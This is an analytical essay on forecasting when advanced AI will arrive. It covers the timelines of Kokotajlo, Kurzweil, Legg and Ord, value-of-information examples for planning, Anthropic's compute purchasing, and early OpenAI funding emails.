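Yudkowsky's character in the 2021 dialogue says that people almost never predict correctly when a new invention will arrive until it is two years away, and often not even then. Kokotajlo may turn out to be an exception. In November 2020 he gave 2030, and his median has stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030 ever since. If AI of the kind he describes arrives in those years, he will have predicted it a decade ahead, to within about three years. But he had said 2050 only months earlier, and in 2021 Lifland, who now works with him and largely agrees, said 2060. A builder at the time had no reliable way to know which forecast to follow.

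As the event approaches, measurement errors move the forecast date less, because the quantities forecasters extrapolate grow faster. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, an error of a factor of *F* in its present size moves the date by *d* × log₂ *F*. A tenfold error moved Eder's 2003 forecast by five years. With Kokotajlo's five-month doubling, the same error moves the date by about seventeen months. Forecasters also get the feedback that Armstrong and Sotala found missing, because competing forecasts can be checked in a year. Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any video game on Steam, the online game store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by then.

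Still, even forecasts for a single year go wrong in both directions. Forecasters as a group expected AI to score higher on standard tests in 2025 than it did, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, while Cotra's expectations for 2026 looked too low by March. Epoch AI also points out that two people can expect the same test scores but give very different dates for human-level AI if only one of them thinks the tests measure progress towards it. Good short-range forecasts of scores will not settle this disagreement.

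Compounding growth makes the last stretch before a Singularity easier to date, but also short. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the speed-up METR found at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A builder who waited for evidence that good before making plans would have only that year to carry them out. In 2000, the best available evidence supported a range of several decades. Yudkowsky could reasonably have concluded that the Singularity might come within his working life, but not that he had until 2010.

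## Whether a better estimate would change what builders do

A builder who can only narrow the date to a range of several decades may still know enough to choose a plan. Decision theorists judge a forecast by its value of information, which is how much it improves the outcome of a decision, on average. By this measure, even a perfectly accurate forecast has no value if the builder would have done the same thing without it.

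### A choice between two projects

Take an invented example. A group can afford only one of two projects and fears that a rival technology will arrive first, as Yudkowsky feared that nanotechnology would. The fast project adds 0.10 to the group's chance of success if the rival arrives within ten years, and 0.12 if it arrives later. The slow project takes more than ten years, so it adds nothing if the rival arrives early, but it adds 0.30 if the rival arrives late. If *p* is the chance of early arrival, the projects are worth

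Fast: 0.10*p* + 0.12(1 − *p*)

Slow: 0.30(1 − *p*)

and they are equally good when *p* = 0.18 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 64%.

| Chance of early arrival | Fast project adds | Slow project adds | Better project | Value of knowing for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.116 | 0.240 | Slow | 0.020 |
| 50% | 0.110 | 0.150 | Slow | 0.050 |
| About 64% | 0.107 | 0.107 | Either | 0.064 |
| 80% | 0.104 | 0.060 | Fast | 0.036 |
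| 95% | 0.101 | 0.015 | Fast | 0.009 |

Two members who put the chance at 20% and 50% disagree widely, but both would choose the slow project, so settling their disagreement would not change the plan. Members who put it at 60% and 70% nearly agree, yet they would choose different projects. Even then, the wrong choice would leave the group worse off by less than 0.02, because the two projects are almost equally good when the chance is that close to 64%.

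The last column shows what the group would gain by learning beforehand whether the rival was coming early. At 50%, it would choose the slow project without this knowledge. Half the time it would learn that the rival was coming early and switch to the fast project, gaining 0.10, so the knowledge is worth 0.05. At 95%, it would choose the fast project without the knowledge. Only one time in twenty would it learn that it had longer and switch to the slow project, gaining 0.18, so the knowledge is worth about 0.009.

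Real forecasters cannot offer certainty. Suppose the group starts at 50% and commissions a study that will move its estimate to either 40% or 60%. The study is worthless because the slow project is better at both estimates. A study that will move the estimate to either 20% or 80% is worth 0.022, less than half as much as certainty, and the group still has to subtract the money and time the study takes.

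The people on the old email lists therefore disagreed partly because they had different builders in mind. Clemmensen had only one plan, to go as fast as possible, so a forecast was no use to him. Yudkowsky was choosing between AI and slower routes in 2000, so a forecast could have helped him. But he needed to know how likely nanotechnology was to arrive before each of them, which can't be worked out from the most likely year for each.

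### Waiting for faster computers

Some plans do depend directly on a rate of progress. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (December 1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and three colleagues at the University of Arizona's Steward Observatory asked whether someone with a long calculation to run and a fixed budget for a computer should start at once or wait and buy a faster machine. They wrote the paper in two days, according to a footnote, but its mathematics is sound.

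They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a job would take *N* months on today's machine and its owner waits *s* months before buying one, it will finish after

*s* + *N* × 2^(−*s*/18) months.

Waiting can lead to an earlier finish only if *N* is greater than 18 ÷ ln 2, or about 26 months. For a shorter job, each month of waiting saves less than a month of computing. For a longer one, the best wait is 26 × ln(*N* ÷ 26) months, after which the calculation always takes 26 months. A 60-month job therefore finishes earliest if its owner waits about 22 months. It is then done at month 48, a year earlier than if it had started immediately.

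Thirteen years later, the chemist Daan Frenkel framed the same calculation as a race between a research group that starts right away and a competitor that waits. In *Simulations*, a warning to people who run simulations, Frenkel (2012) concluded that nobody should buy a computer for a calculation that will take it several years. He added that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

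Suppose the growth of computing power has already slowed to one doubling every 36 months. Somebody who waits 22 months will then finish the 60-month job at month 61, a month later than if they had started at once. The best wait is only about seven months, and it saves about two weeks.

The best plan depends on how fast hardware improves, but a better estimate of that rate helps little. Waiting 22 months brings the finish forward by a year if hardware improves quickly and delays it by about a month if hardware improves slowly. The owner should therefore wait if the faster rate has more than about a one in ten chance of being right. If both rates are equally likely, learning the true one beforehand would bring the finish forward by less than a month on average.

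Waiting for faster hardware is less attractive for research than for a fixed calculation. The owner of a calculation knows how much work it involves, and chip makers will improve the hardware without the owner's help. Somebody trying to build AI does not know how much work remains, and finding out is a large part of the job. Frenkel observed that a scientist in the 1960s could have used Moore's law to predict fairly accurately how large a system people would be able to simulate in 2012. The same scientist could not have predicted the new methods for studying rare events, some of which brought larger gains than the hardware did. If researchers had all waited for faster computers, nobody would have developed those methods.

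In a second invented example, a 60-month project consists of 30 months of thinking, which no computer can speed up, followed by what would be 30 months of computing on today's machine. A team that starts thinking now and buys its computer in month 30 will get one about three times as fast as today's, and will finish in month 39. If it waits 22 months before starting, it will finish in month 56. If hardware doubles in speed only every 36 months, the team that starts now will finish in month 47. It still gains nothing by waiting, so it can ignore the forecast and start now.

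This holds only if the thinking needs little computing power. That was a reasonable assumption for Yudkowsky in 2000, when he thought the main obstacle was understanding how a mind works. AI researchers now learn much of what they know from experiments on very large machines, so they have more reason to care when those machines will be available.

### Dates that depend on effort

Using a forecast date to decide how hard to work is also circular, because the date depends on how hard people work. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 4*, an essay from around the end of the 2000s, answers the question of when with "It depends." The essay says a major, well-funded effort that tried many routes at once might produce early laboratory prototypes of nanomachines within a decade. The writer expected no such effort and so thought 2030 or even 2040 was a better estimate. For comparison, the essay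 asks how soon after 1960 people would have reached the Moon without the Apollo project.

To predict correctly in 1960 that people would land on the Moon in 1969, a forecaster would also have had to predict that the American government would decide to pay for it. The forecast might have helped a newspaper editor, but it would have been useless to an official deciding whether to fund Apollo, because it depended on that decision.

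A funder in the official's position can be badly misled. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of arriving within ten years if the funder pays for a large programme and a 20% chance otherwise. An outsider who thinks the funder equally likely to pay or not will forecast

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%.

The funder may see the 50% figure, decide that the technology is doing well enough without help, and keep the money. The chance then drops to 20%. The funder needed to know that the programme would add 60 percentage points, which the 50% figure does not show.

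Forecasters can avoid much of the problem by giving a separate forecast for each course of action. The Foresight essay does this for nanotechnology, and the gap between its two forecasts suggests that a full-scale effort would save ten to twenty years. A builder needs both forecasts, but Yudkowsky's CRNS dates cover only the case in which nobody intervenes.

However, nobody can check both forecasts. No government or company made the full-scale effort that the Foresight writer described, so nobody can tell whether it would have worked in a decade. Builders are most likely to be overconfident about this kind of forecast, because it concerns what they could achieve if they had the money.

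The number of forecasts a planner needs also grows quickly with the number of technologies, because progress in one can affect another. The Foresight writer expected AI to attract more investment as it approached human ability, which would speed up its progress. AI engineers could then greatly shorten the time between the first nanomachines and useful products. The date for nanotechnology therefore depends on the date for AI, which depends on funding. If governments may or may not support each of three technologies, a planner needs forecasts for eight combinations. Rivals who read the forecasts may also change their own plans.

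The circularity matters much less to a small group. If a dozen programmers can move the date of AI by only a month, a forecast will be about as accurate whether or not it accounts for them. They can treat the date as almost entirely outside their control, as Clemmensen's Law would suggest for most kinds of work, but a government or a leading AI company cannot. Yudkowsky led a tiny group that he believed could bring AI forward by more than a decade. If he was right, his forecast depended more on his own plans than on anything else.

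### What people said they would do differently

Yudkowsky once said what he would do if the Singularity were much further away. In January 2013, someone commenting on a post by ahartell (2013), *Update on Kim Suozzi (cancer patient in want of cryonics)*, asked Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked with the Singularity Institute, when he expected the Singularity. Shulman replied that his median for roughly human-level AI was near the end of the century, if no catastrophe stopped progress. Yudkowsky, whose own median was more like 2035, was astonished.

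He answered that if he believed this, he would "breathe a huge sigh of relief". He would buy better coverage for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. He would put almost all his time and funding into launching the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that teaches people to think more clearly, and would write much more about biological catastrophes and global warming. He might still work on making AI friendly, since he was better suited to it than to other work, but he would write mainly for his successors.

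A difference of more than forty years in the estimate would have changed where the money went and whom Yudkowsky wrote for, but perhaps not the problem he worked on. The effect would have been large for a funder but modest for a researcher. Yudkowsky did not accept Shulman's estimate, so this effect was hypothetical.

Another commenter was puzzled that the Institute's core researchers had not agreed on a probability distribution long before, given how central the question was. Yudkowsky said he had not known Shulman's estimate, which Shulman gave as 2083 when Yudkowsky asked him in person. Shulman said they had discussed similar timelines the previous year. If such an estimate could change how Yudkowsky used almost all his time and funding, comparing estimates would have been one of the most valuable uses of an afternoon at the Institute.

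Yudkowsky asked how they could get more information. He also listed what he would conclude if AI arrived only in 2120 and no great catastrophe had delayed it, including that Moore's law had almost stopped within ten or twenty years of 2013 and that academic AI research had stagnated. A builder who cannot settle a disagreement now can use such a list to see which news should change the plan. Shulman pointed out that the slowdown in Moore's law was already expected, since chip makers thought their components would shrink to the size of atoms in about that time.

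In an online discussion around 2010, a participant who doubted that AI was near considered a change in the opposite direction. The participant had just learned that Shane Legg, who would soon co-found the AI company DeepMind, thought 2025 was the most likely year for AI's arrival. If AI really was fifteen years away, the participant agreed with Yudkowsky that people should be in "crunch" mode, gathering resources for research on friendly AI.

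Somebody else replied that they should be in crunch mode anyway, because much of the probability fell within the next fifteen years even if the median was 2050, and that a 15% chance of a sudden takeoff before 2020 called for a very different response from a 0.5% chance. Work that is useful only if AI comes before 2020 is worth thirty times as much at 15% as at 0.5%. Both figures are compatible with a median of 2050, so a person who knows only the median cannot tell whether to do that work.

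The doubter was not persuaded, but thought there was about a 5% probability that mainstream scientists had overlooked a large chance of superhuman AI within fifteen years. That was enough to make it worth learning more about the subject and questioning people in universities. This was sensible because asking questions took far less effort than going into crunch mode, and the answers might have shown whether crunch mode was necessary.

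The same person argued that scientists could not believe AI was fifteen years away, because they did not behave as if it was. Another participant, who did expect AI fairly soon, considered how the belief had changed his own behaviour and decided the matter was more complicated. A third thought that even people who feel especially far-sighted plan only about five years ahead, so nobody should expect them to change their lives for something fifteen years away. This is a problem for the whole case for better forecasts, because people may accept an early date and carry on as before.

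Readers of Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* had a similar exchange about a twenty-year gap between two forecasts. The post reviewed Cotra's forecast, which gave transformative AI an even chance of arriving by 2052. Yudkowsky expected it sooner and had half-seriously offered even odds on 2030. One commenter insisted that readers should care about the difference because it affected most people's lives in many small ways and some people's in large ones.

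This commenter was working to prevent an AI catastrophe, a field where researchers' time was scarcer than money and there were far more projects than anybody could finish. Beliefs about dates helped researchers choose among those projects, both directly and because the date is a clue to how suddenly AI will improve and what sort of AI it will be. They also affected the commenter's family plans. The commenter would have another child if the expected wait went back up to thirty years, and would have had none if the expected wait had already been ten years when the commenter was deciding three years earlier.

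A forecast can't help with a decision that someone has already made and cannot undo. This commenter had evidently expected the Singularity to come later when deciding to have a child, and had since changed the estimate. Forecasts have kept changing. In 2026, Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that a date around the 2050s no longer seemed plausible and that most of the discussion was now about dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

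Another reader of the review thought a few more years would make little difference. Alexander had compared the question to the explosion of the sun, which nobody could prevent. The reader suspected that AI was similar, because the world's best minds could not yet work out how to get an AI guarding a diamond to report truthfully whether the diamond was still there. A little more preparation would probably not help them. If so, a better date would not help researchers, though it might still help somebody a great deal in deciding whether to have a child.

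### Planning for a wide spread

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that most people should have "broad timelines" for AI, a probability distribution over many years, instead of trying to decide whether it will come soon or late. They should then plan for the whole range. His reasons were that well-informed people disagree too much for anybody to be confident of a narrow range, and that most of those people have wide ranges themselves.

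Ord's main example was Kokotajlo's forecast early that year for AI that matches the top human experts, which had a median of 2030. The most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such an AI would exist by then. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050. Ord divided the forecast by American presidential term, which put the chance of arrival at 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

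Ord's own forecast was wider still, with a median of 2038 and a central 80% range of three to a hundred years away. It was for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

Ord warned against two responses to a range of credible dates. A minister might hear that experts consider many dates credible and choose the most convenient one. Ord compared this to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as usual because experts also consider it credible that it won't erupt. Others might wait for better evidence, but Ord thought the uncertainty would probably last until shortly before the event, when only the bluntest responses would be left.

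He recommended that governments and academics do more to prepare for an early arrival, since that is when they will be least ready. But he suspected that people already working on AI safety were focusing too much on that possibility and neglecting projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book.

Ord tested this on his own work. He had once thought there was no time to write another book, because a book has an effect only about five years after planning begins. By 2026 he gave transformative AI only about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so a book kept 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. To match a project that has its effect immediately, the book would need to be 1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25 times as good.

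One reader who replied to Ord gave an even chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. By that estimate, the book needs to be 1 ÷ 0.50 = 2 times as good as the alternative to be worth writing. Although the two forecasts look very different, they lead to different choices only for books between 1.25 and 2 times as good as the alternative.

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. These estimates set a higher bar for writing a new book, because none could take effect by then. A writer who agreed with them would want the book to be at least 1.5 to 3 times as good as the alternative.

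Ord acknowledged that a slow project has another drawback besides the chance of being too late. Fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, so an extra person can achieve more by working on it directly today. Taking everything into account, he guessed that if someone's best option needed five to ten years to produce results, it would remain the best about half the time.

The reader with the shorter forecast thought most people should still concentrate on early dates, because work is easier to design for a world much like today's and because an early arrival is more dangerous, so there is more harm to prevent. The reader also thought that work aimed at an early arrival usually remained useful if AI came late, while the reverse was less often true.

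That last claim matters more to the decision than a moderate change in the date. In the invented example, the fast project was worth only 0.12 if the rival came late. If it were worth 0.25, the group should choose it whenever the chance of early arrival was above

0.05 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 33%,

instead of 64%. A group that believed 50% would switch to the fast project without changing its forecast at all. It might learn more by asking how useful its fast project would be in fifteen years than by refining the date.

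Ord would reply to this kind of argument that fifteen years is a long time. If transformative AI came in 2035, different companies might be leading the field, China might have caught up in making chips, and unemployment might have turned the public against AI. Plans that depend on the present government or laboratories would then have lost much of their value. Somebody who expects a late date should therefore want general skills and lasting institutions, and spend less time following daily news about which company is ahead.

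A community can prepare for several dates at once, with some people preparing for 2028 and others for 2045. This is hard for one person, who would have to leave a long project, such as a book, half finished to make time for urgent work. The community's members do not need to agree on a date, as long as they agree roughly how many people should prepare for each one.

### Buying computers before the revenue arrives

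Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has to make this kind of decision with hundreds of billions of dollars. In February 2026 he told Patel he had a hunch, which he put at about even odds, that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" was one to three years away. He was at least 95% sure it would come within ten years. Patel asked why, in that case, Anthropic was being more cautious than its competitors about buying computing capacity.

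Amodei answered that he was worried about when customers would start paying trillions of dollars for the technology. He felt fairly sure when it would arrive, but much less sure when that revenue would follow. The revenue might take another one or two years, or possibly five, and a company has to order data centres one or two years before it can use them.

Amodei gave a rough example. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at an annual rate of about $10 billion at the beginning of 2026. If this continued, it would reach $100 billion at the end of the year and $1 trillion at the end of 2027, so Anthropic could order $1 trillion of computing a year for five years, starting then. If the growth came a year late, Anthropic would have only $100 billion of revenue to pay for that order. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would have $250 billion. Amodei said that even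 with $800 billion, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company from bankruptcy.

At tenfold yearly growth, revenue climbs from $800 billion to $1 trillion in

log₁₀(1,000 ÷ 800) × 52 ≈ 5 weeks.

Taken literally, this means that a five-week error in the forecast would ruin Anthropic. A better forecast would be enormously valuable to Amodei, but nobody can date the effects of AI precisely enough to justify the largest order.

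Amodei therefore chose an amount that Anthropic could survive if his forecast was wrong. The company would buy enough to support revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and accept that it might have to turn customers away if growth continued at full speed. It would lose sales and some research if it bought too little, but buying too much could bankrupt it. Patel objected that a competitor who bought $1 trillion worth might pull ahead, and Amodei replied that the competitor might go bankrupt first.

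Patel thought this was how someone would behave if they expected AI to take ten years to generate trillions of dollars. Amodei denied holding that view and said he found it hard to imagine that the industry would not have trillions in revenue before 2030. The purchases could fit either view. When one kind of error would be fatal to a company, it may place similar orders whether it expects success in two years or ten, so outsiders cannot reliably infer its beliefs from what it buys.

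Amodei also described the effects of smaller forecasting errors. A company has to choose its total computing capacity in advance, and demand then determines how much of it goes to customers. If the company underestimates demand, it makes a large profit but has few computers left for research. If it overestimates demand, it loses money but has more than enough computers for research. He called this a "hellish demand prediction problem". The circularity also applies here, because using spare computers for research may make the next AI arrive sooner.

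His caution soon left Anthropic short of computing capacity. Amodei later said that the company's revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 alone, and it had to find more capacity quickly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports from an amended share-offering document that by November Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion was due within twelve months, and the company expected to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. That is a little over $100 billion a year, about a tenth of the yearly amount that Amodei had refused to order in February.

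The risk he described remains. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic must pay for its computers while its customers can leave at any time. On 19 November, Amodei said on CNBC that it was difficult to predict how much computing the company would need (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult*, 2026). The Chinese news outlet Jiemian (界面) reported in *Anthropic CEO回应9000亿美元AI投入承诺* (2026) that he considered the $900 billion less enormous when compared with Anthropic's cash and revenue. He added that the company usually made conservative estimates of its future needs.

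Anthropic has also reduced its need for a good forecast by paying for flexibility. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in an earlier amendment that the company was spending $5.0 billion a quarter on short-term computing. This costs more than long-term capacity but covers unforeseen demand. Another $213.8 billion of its arrangements were conditional or gave someone the right to end them.

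A simple rule shows how much forecasting this saves. Suppose that a unit of computing costs $1 if a company orders it years ahead, whether or not it turns out to need it, and $1.50 if it waits and buys only when the need arises. Ordering ahead is cheaper if the chance of needing the unit is above

1 ÷ 1.50 ≈ 67%.

Before adding each block of capacity, the company has to judge whether it is at least two-thirds likely to use that block. It can decide on the remaining blocks later, and it doesn't have to know when demand will reach a trillion dollars.

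The rule works only if somebody still has computers to sell when the need arises. That is least likely when AI is advancing fastest and every company wants more computers. Anthropic's largest flexible supplier is SpaceX, under two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Beginning in 2027, either side can end them on 90 days' notice, and SpaceX could do so before Anthropic's replacement capacity is ready.

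## Whether published dates bring in people and money

A date too vague to plan by may still help builders persuade other people. They need recruits, donors and investors, who may ignore a machine expected some day but act on one expected in 2028. The date does not have to be right, as long as enough people believe it while the builders are raising money.

It is hard to show that a published date ever brought in people or money. A group may choose a plan because of a date, choose the plan first and use the date to justify it, or publish the date as an advertisement. The same sentence in a letter to a donor could fit all three. To tell which is true, we would need to know what the donor would have done if the date had been twenty years later. Without that, the best evidence is the order of events and the reasons people gave at the time.

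### How Kurzweil arrived at 2045

The best-known date comes from Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his calculation, which measures computing power in calculations per second.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Yearly world spending on computing | $10¹² | $10¹² |
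| New computing power built each year | At least 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| All living human brains together | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| New machines compared with all brains | About equal | A billion times greater |

The world spent more than $100 billion a year on computing when Kurzweil wrote, and he assumed this would reach $1 trillion by 2030. If $1,000 bought 10¹⁷ calculations per second, people would then be adding 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second of capacity every year. He estimated that all human brains together had the same capacity, or 10¹⁶ each for ten billion people. He thought life would not yet have changed profoundly enough to call this the Singularity, which he dated to the mid-2040s, when each year's new machines would have a billion times the power of all human brains.

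AI Impacts found no clear reason for choosing a threshold of a billion times. It might make sense as an upper limit, by which something disruptive should already have happened. If computing power grows at a steady rate between 2032 and 2045, lowering the threshold to a thousand times moves the date from 2045 to about 2036.

The growth rate matters even more. A billionfold increase takes 30 doublings, and fitting them into 13 years requires one about every five months. At one doubling every eighteen months, they would take 45 years, and the Singularity would move to about 2077. Kurzweil expected growth to keep speeding up. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, looked at fifty years of supercomputers and found some evidence of this acceleration, but doubted that it would last much longer.

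Kurzweil acknowledged that hardware was not enough. He argued that the software would come from studying the brain, and that this research was also growing exponentially, since the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about once a year. But he did not derive a date for the software from this growth, so he didn't show that it would be ready when the hardware was.

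Readers can still follow the calculation and check its early steps against the news, which makes it far more persuasive than a promise that AI will come some day. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post of December 2009, Legg recalled people telling him in 1990, and again in 2000, that supercomputers could not keep improving exponentially for another decade. "Ha ha, told you so!" he wrote. Each such success makes the whole curve more believable, but it supports only the top row of the table, not the claims that a billion is the right threshold or that the software will be ready.

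A predicted year also lets people compare the event's timing with their own plans, such as a career or the life of an investment fund. And it gives critics something to bet against, because nobody can lose a bet that something will happen eventually. Kurzweil bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince people in conversation that it is human.

Kurzweil attracted an audience. In 2009 a commenter on an essay about the Singularity guessed that 10,000 times as many people had become fans of it through his work as through the Singularity Institute's online forums. The number is only a guess, but the direction is plausible. The Institute's dates were decades earlier than Kurzweil's 2045, so if an early date were enough to bring in supporters, the Institute should have had more of them. But Kurzweil was also a famous inventor who wrote popular books,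 so the comparison can't show how much his dates contributed. The commenter added that most of these people were simply fans. They were of little use to the Institute, which wanted programmers and had once thought it might need $100 million or more to meet its deadline.

### What failed promises cost

In October 2000, Lias complained that overconfident dates had made AI a joke to outsiders. Leitl supported him with an account of the 1980s written from the point of view of the companies that sold Lisp, then the favourite programming language of AI researchers. Early promoters had led businesses to expect too much from expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules. When the systems disappointed, some people blamed the Lisp companies.

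This is one side's account of a dispute, and it concerns products already on sale rather than dates for human-level AI. But it identifies a real problem with using dates to attract support. A bold prediction brings the forecaster attention immediately, but the whole field shares the embarrassment if it fails, so a forecaster who considers only his own interests will predict too boldly.

Many researchers who had lived through this refused to give dates afterwards, which a participant in an online discussion around 2010 called a "strong taboo". Others moved their dates further into the future. Legg also wrote, in the comments below his own forecast, that most of the researchers he knew who were interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning a machine that can do the range of mental work that people can) never mentioned it in their papers, because they worried that other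 academics would call them cranks.

The taboo probably protected individual careers, but it also distorted what outsiders heard. If people who remember the last failure keep quiet, donors and journalists get their dates from people who don't remember it or don't mind the risk. Some of those dates then turn out to be wrong, which gives cautious people another reason to keep quiet.

Mike Treder, a transhumanist and former managing director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, argued in *Singing the Singularity* (2009) that people who insist that such an uncertain event is possible, or even inevitable, seem to lack rigour. He asked why anyone should then trust their other recommendations. He also thought that people who expect a superintelligence to solve everything soon may neglect poverty and disease now. Treder himself expected some sort of break driven by intelligence,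 probably before the end of the century. His objection therefore applies to confidence like Kurzweil's, but not to a range of dates that admits uncertainty.

Another drawback is that a builder who publishes an exciting claim to attract supporters cannot stop people from citing it later. One commenter who replied to Treder complained that he had defined the movement with a statement that Yudkowsky had written ten years earlier, as a teenager, and no longer believed. Critics had done the same with Yudkowsky's early dates.

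Nick Szabo, a computer scientist with friends in the movement, was harsher, calling the Singularity incoherent and basically religious, and also "a nifty concept for marketing AI research to investors" who like very risky bets. He was describing the whole idea rather than any date, and he named no investor it had won over. He was right that such investors existed, as DeepMind and OpenAI later found. But he also predicted that specialised programs would easily beat any general intelligence in the marketplace. General-purpose models now dominate it, and investors who believed the marketing did better than those who shared his doubts.

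### Shane Legg and DeepMind

Legg's career is the best evidence that a published forecast can draw someone into trying to build AGI. He told Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* (2023) that around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he came to expect AGI in the 2020s. He took from the book the claims that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. Algorithms that could use both would become more and more valuable, so he thought people would probably find them. He expected that during the 2020s researchers would be able to train machines on more data than a person takes in during a lifetime, and that this would lead to AGI.

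Legg was working as a software engineer when he read the book. According to TIME, he took his forecast seriously enough to go back to university, and he began a doctorate in Switzerland in 2003. He gives the forecast as a reason for that decision. He was remembering events from two decades earlier, and his dates are not quite consistent, since the 2009 post implies that he had been predicting 2025 since about 1999. With either year, the forecast came before the decision.

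The particular date also made starting a doctorate sensible. A student who began in 2003 and expected AGI in 2025 had time to finish and then spend more than fifteen years on the problem. It would have been foolish to start one if they believed Yudkowsky's forecast of 2008 to 2010. Yudkowsky had conceded that Kurzweil's books might accidentally draw people into the work, and Legg is a striking example.

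Legg's forecast is harder to connect with the founding of DeepMind. In a December 2009 post, he wrote that the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI was 2025, that his average estimate was 2028, and that he was 90% confident it would fall between 2018 and 2036. He founded the company with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman the next year, and clearly believed in the date when he did. But he did not mention a company in the post, and wrote that he planned to spend most of 2010 studying algorithms that might do the work of the brain's cortex.

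In *The transformative potential of AGI* (2023), a conversation with Chris Anderson, the head of TED, Legg recalled that the first business plan aimed to build the world's first artificial general intelligence. The goal as he described it had no date. Investors may well have asked for one, and Legg had an answer ready, but neither his account of the plan nor the 2009 post shows that a date brought in money. The forecast led Legg into the field and made founding such a company reasonable. It is impossible to say whether he would have founded it if his forecast had been 2050.

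At DeepMind, Legg used dates to test job applicants rather than to attract them. He told TIME that he would often discuss how soon AGI could arrive and how dangerous it might be "to see how they react". Many people found the subject "completely bonkers", but he wanted colleagues who could think comfortably about machines well beyond those of the day. The test probably put some capable people off. In about 2013, even someone who had already published on AGI safety would join him only part-time, because he feared that full-time safety work might hurt his career.

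The forecast also failed to persuade the field's leaders for many years. TIME reports that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, thought Legg was pretty crazy to make it. In 2023 both abruptly changed their minds and gave a range of five to twenty years. By then machines could hold a conversation and write programs, which was surely better evidence than a curve from 2009.

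Legg still sees an even chance of AGI by 2028, but he now means what he calls "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expects AI to reach the full range of human ability, including inventing new scientific theories, three to six years later. Hassabis uses his date as a warning. He said in May 2026 that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner and, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), that society had only a few years left to prepare.

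### OpenAI's search for capital

OpenAI's founders left a much better record, because Elon Musk, one of them, later sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the emails that the lawsuit and the company made public. In the first, from May 2015, Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" but gave no date for when AI would arrive. He doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be good for somebody other than Google to develop it first.

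The founders did not use a date to recruit in public either. Musk wrote in December 2015 that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. In drafts of its opening, the founders admitted that the outcome was uncertain and the pay low, and appealed to researchers who liked the goal and the nonprofit structure. Musk thought $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, so he proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not. OpenAI says that, as a nonprofit, it received under $45 million from Musk, while other donors gave over $90 million (Fortune, 2024).

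Musk did use a forecast in private to create urgency. In February 2016 he guessed that the chance of DeepMind creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He wanted OpenAI to do whatever it took to hire the best people in the world. But he added that he had found it far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them, so he may have chosen the figure to make his colleagues work harder.

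The clearest link between a date and a request for money is an email that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, sent to Musk and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, on 12 July 2017. OpenAI (2024) published it in answer to Musk's claims. Sutskever expected AI hardware to become ten times faster every year for the next four or five years. In as little as four years, an overnight experiment would use so much computing power that there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", if somebody had the right algorithm. Finding that algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments, which put the possible arrival of AGI at 2023 to 2025.

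He then listed what OpenAI needed:

- an increase from 600 to 5,000 graphics chips as soon as possible, at a cost of up to $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million to run them for a year;
- an increase in staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020;
- hardware so good that no competitor could match it.

All this would eventually take a lot of capital, though he thought AGI needed less than $10 billion of hardware in total. He wrote that the funding would give OpenAI a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

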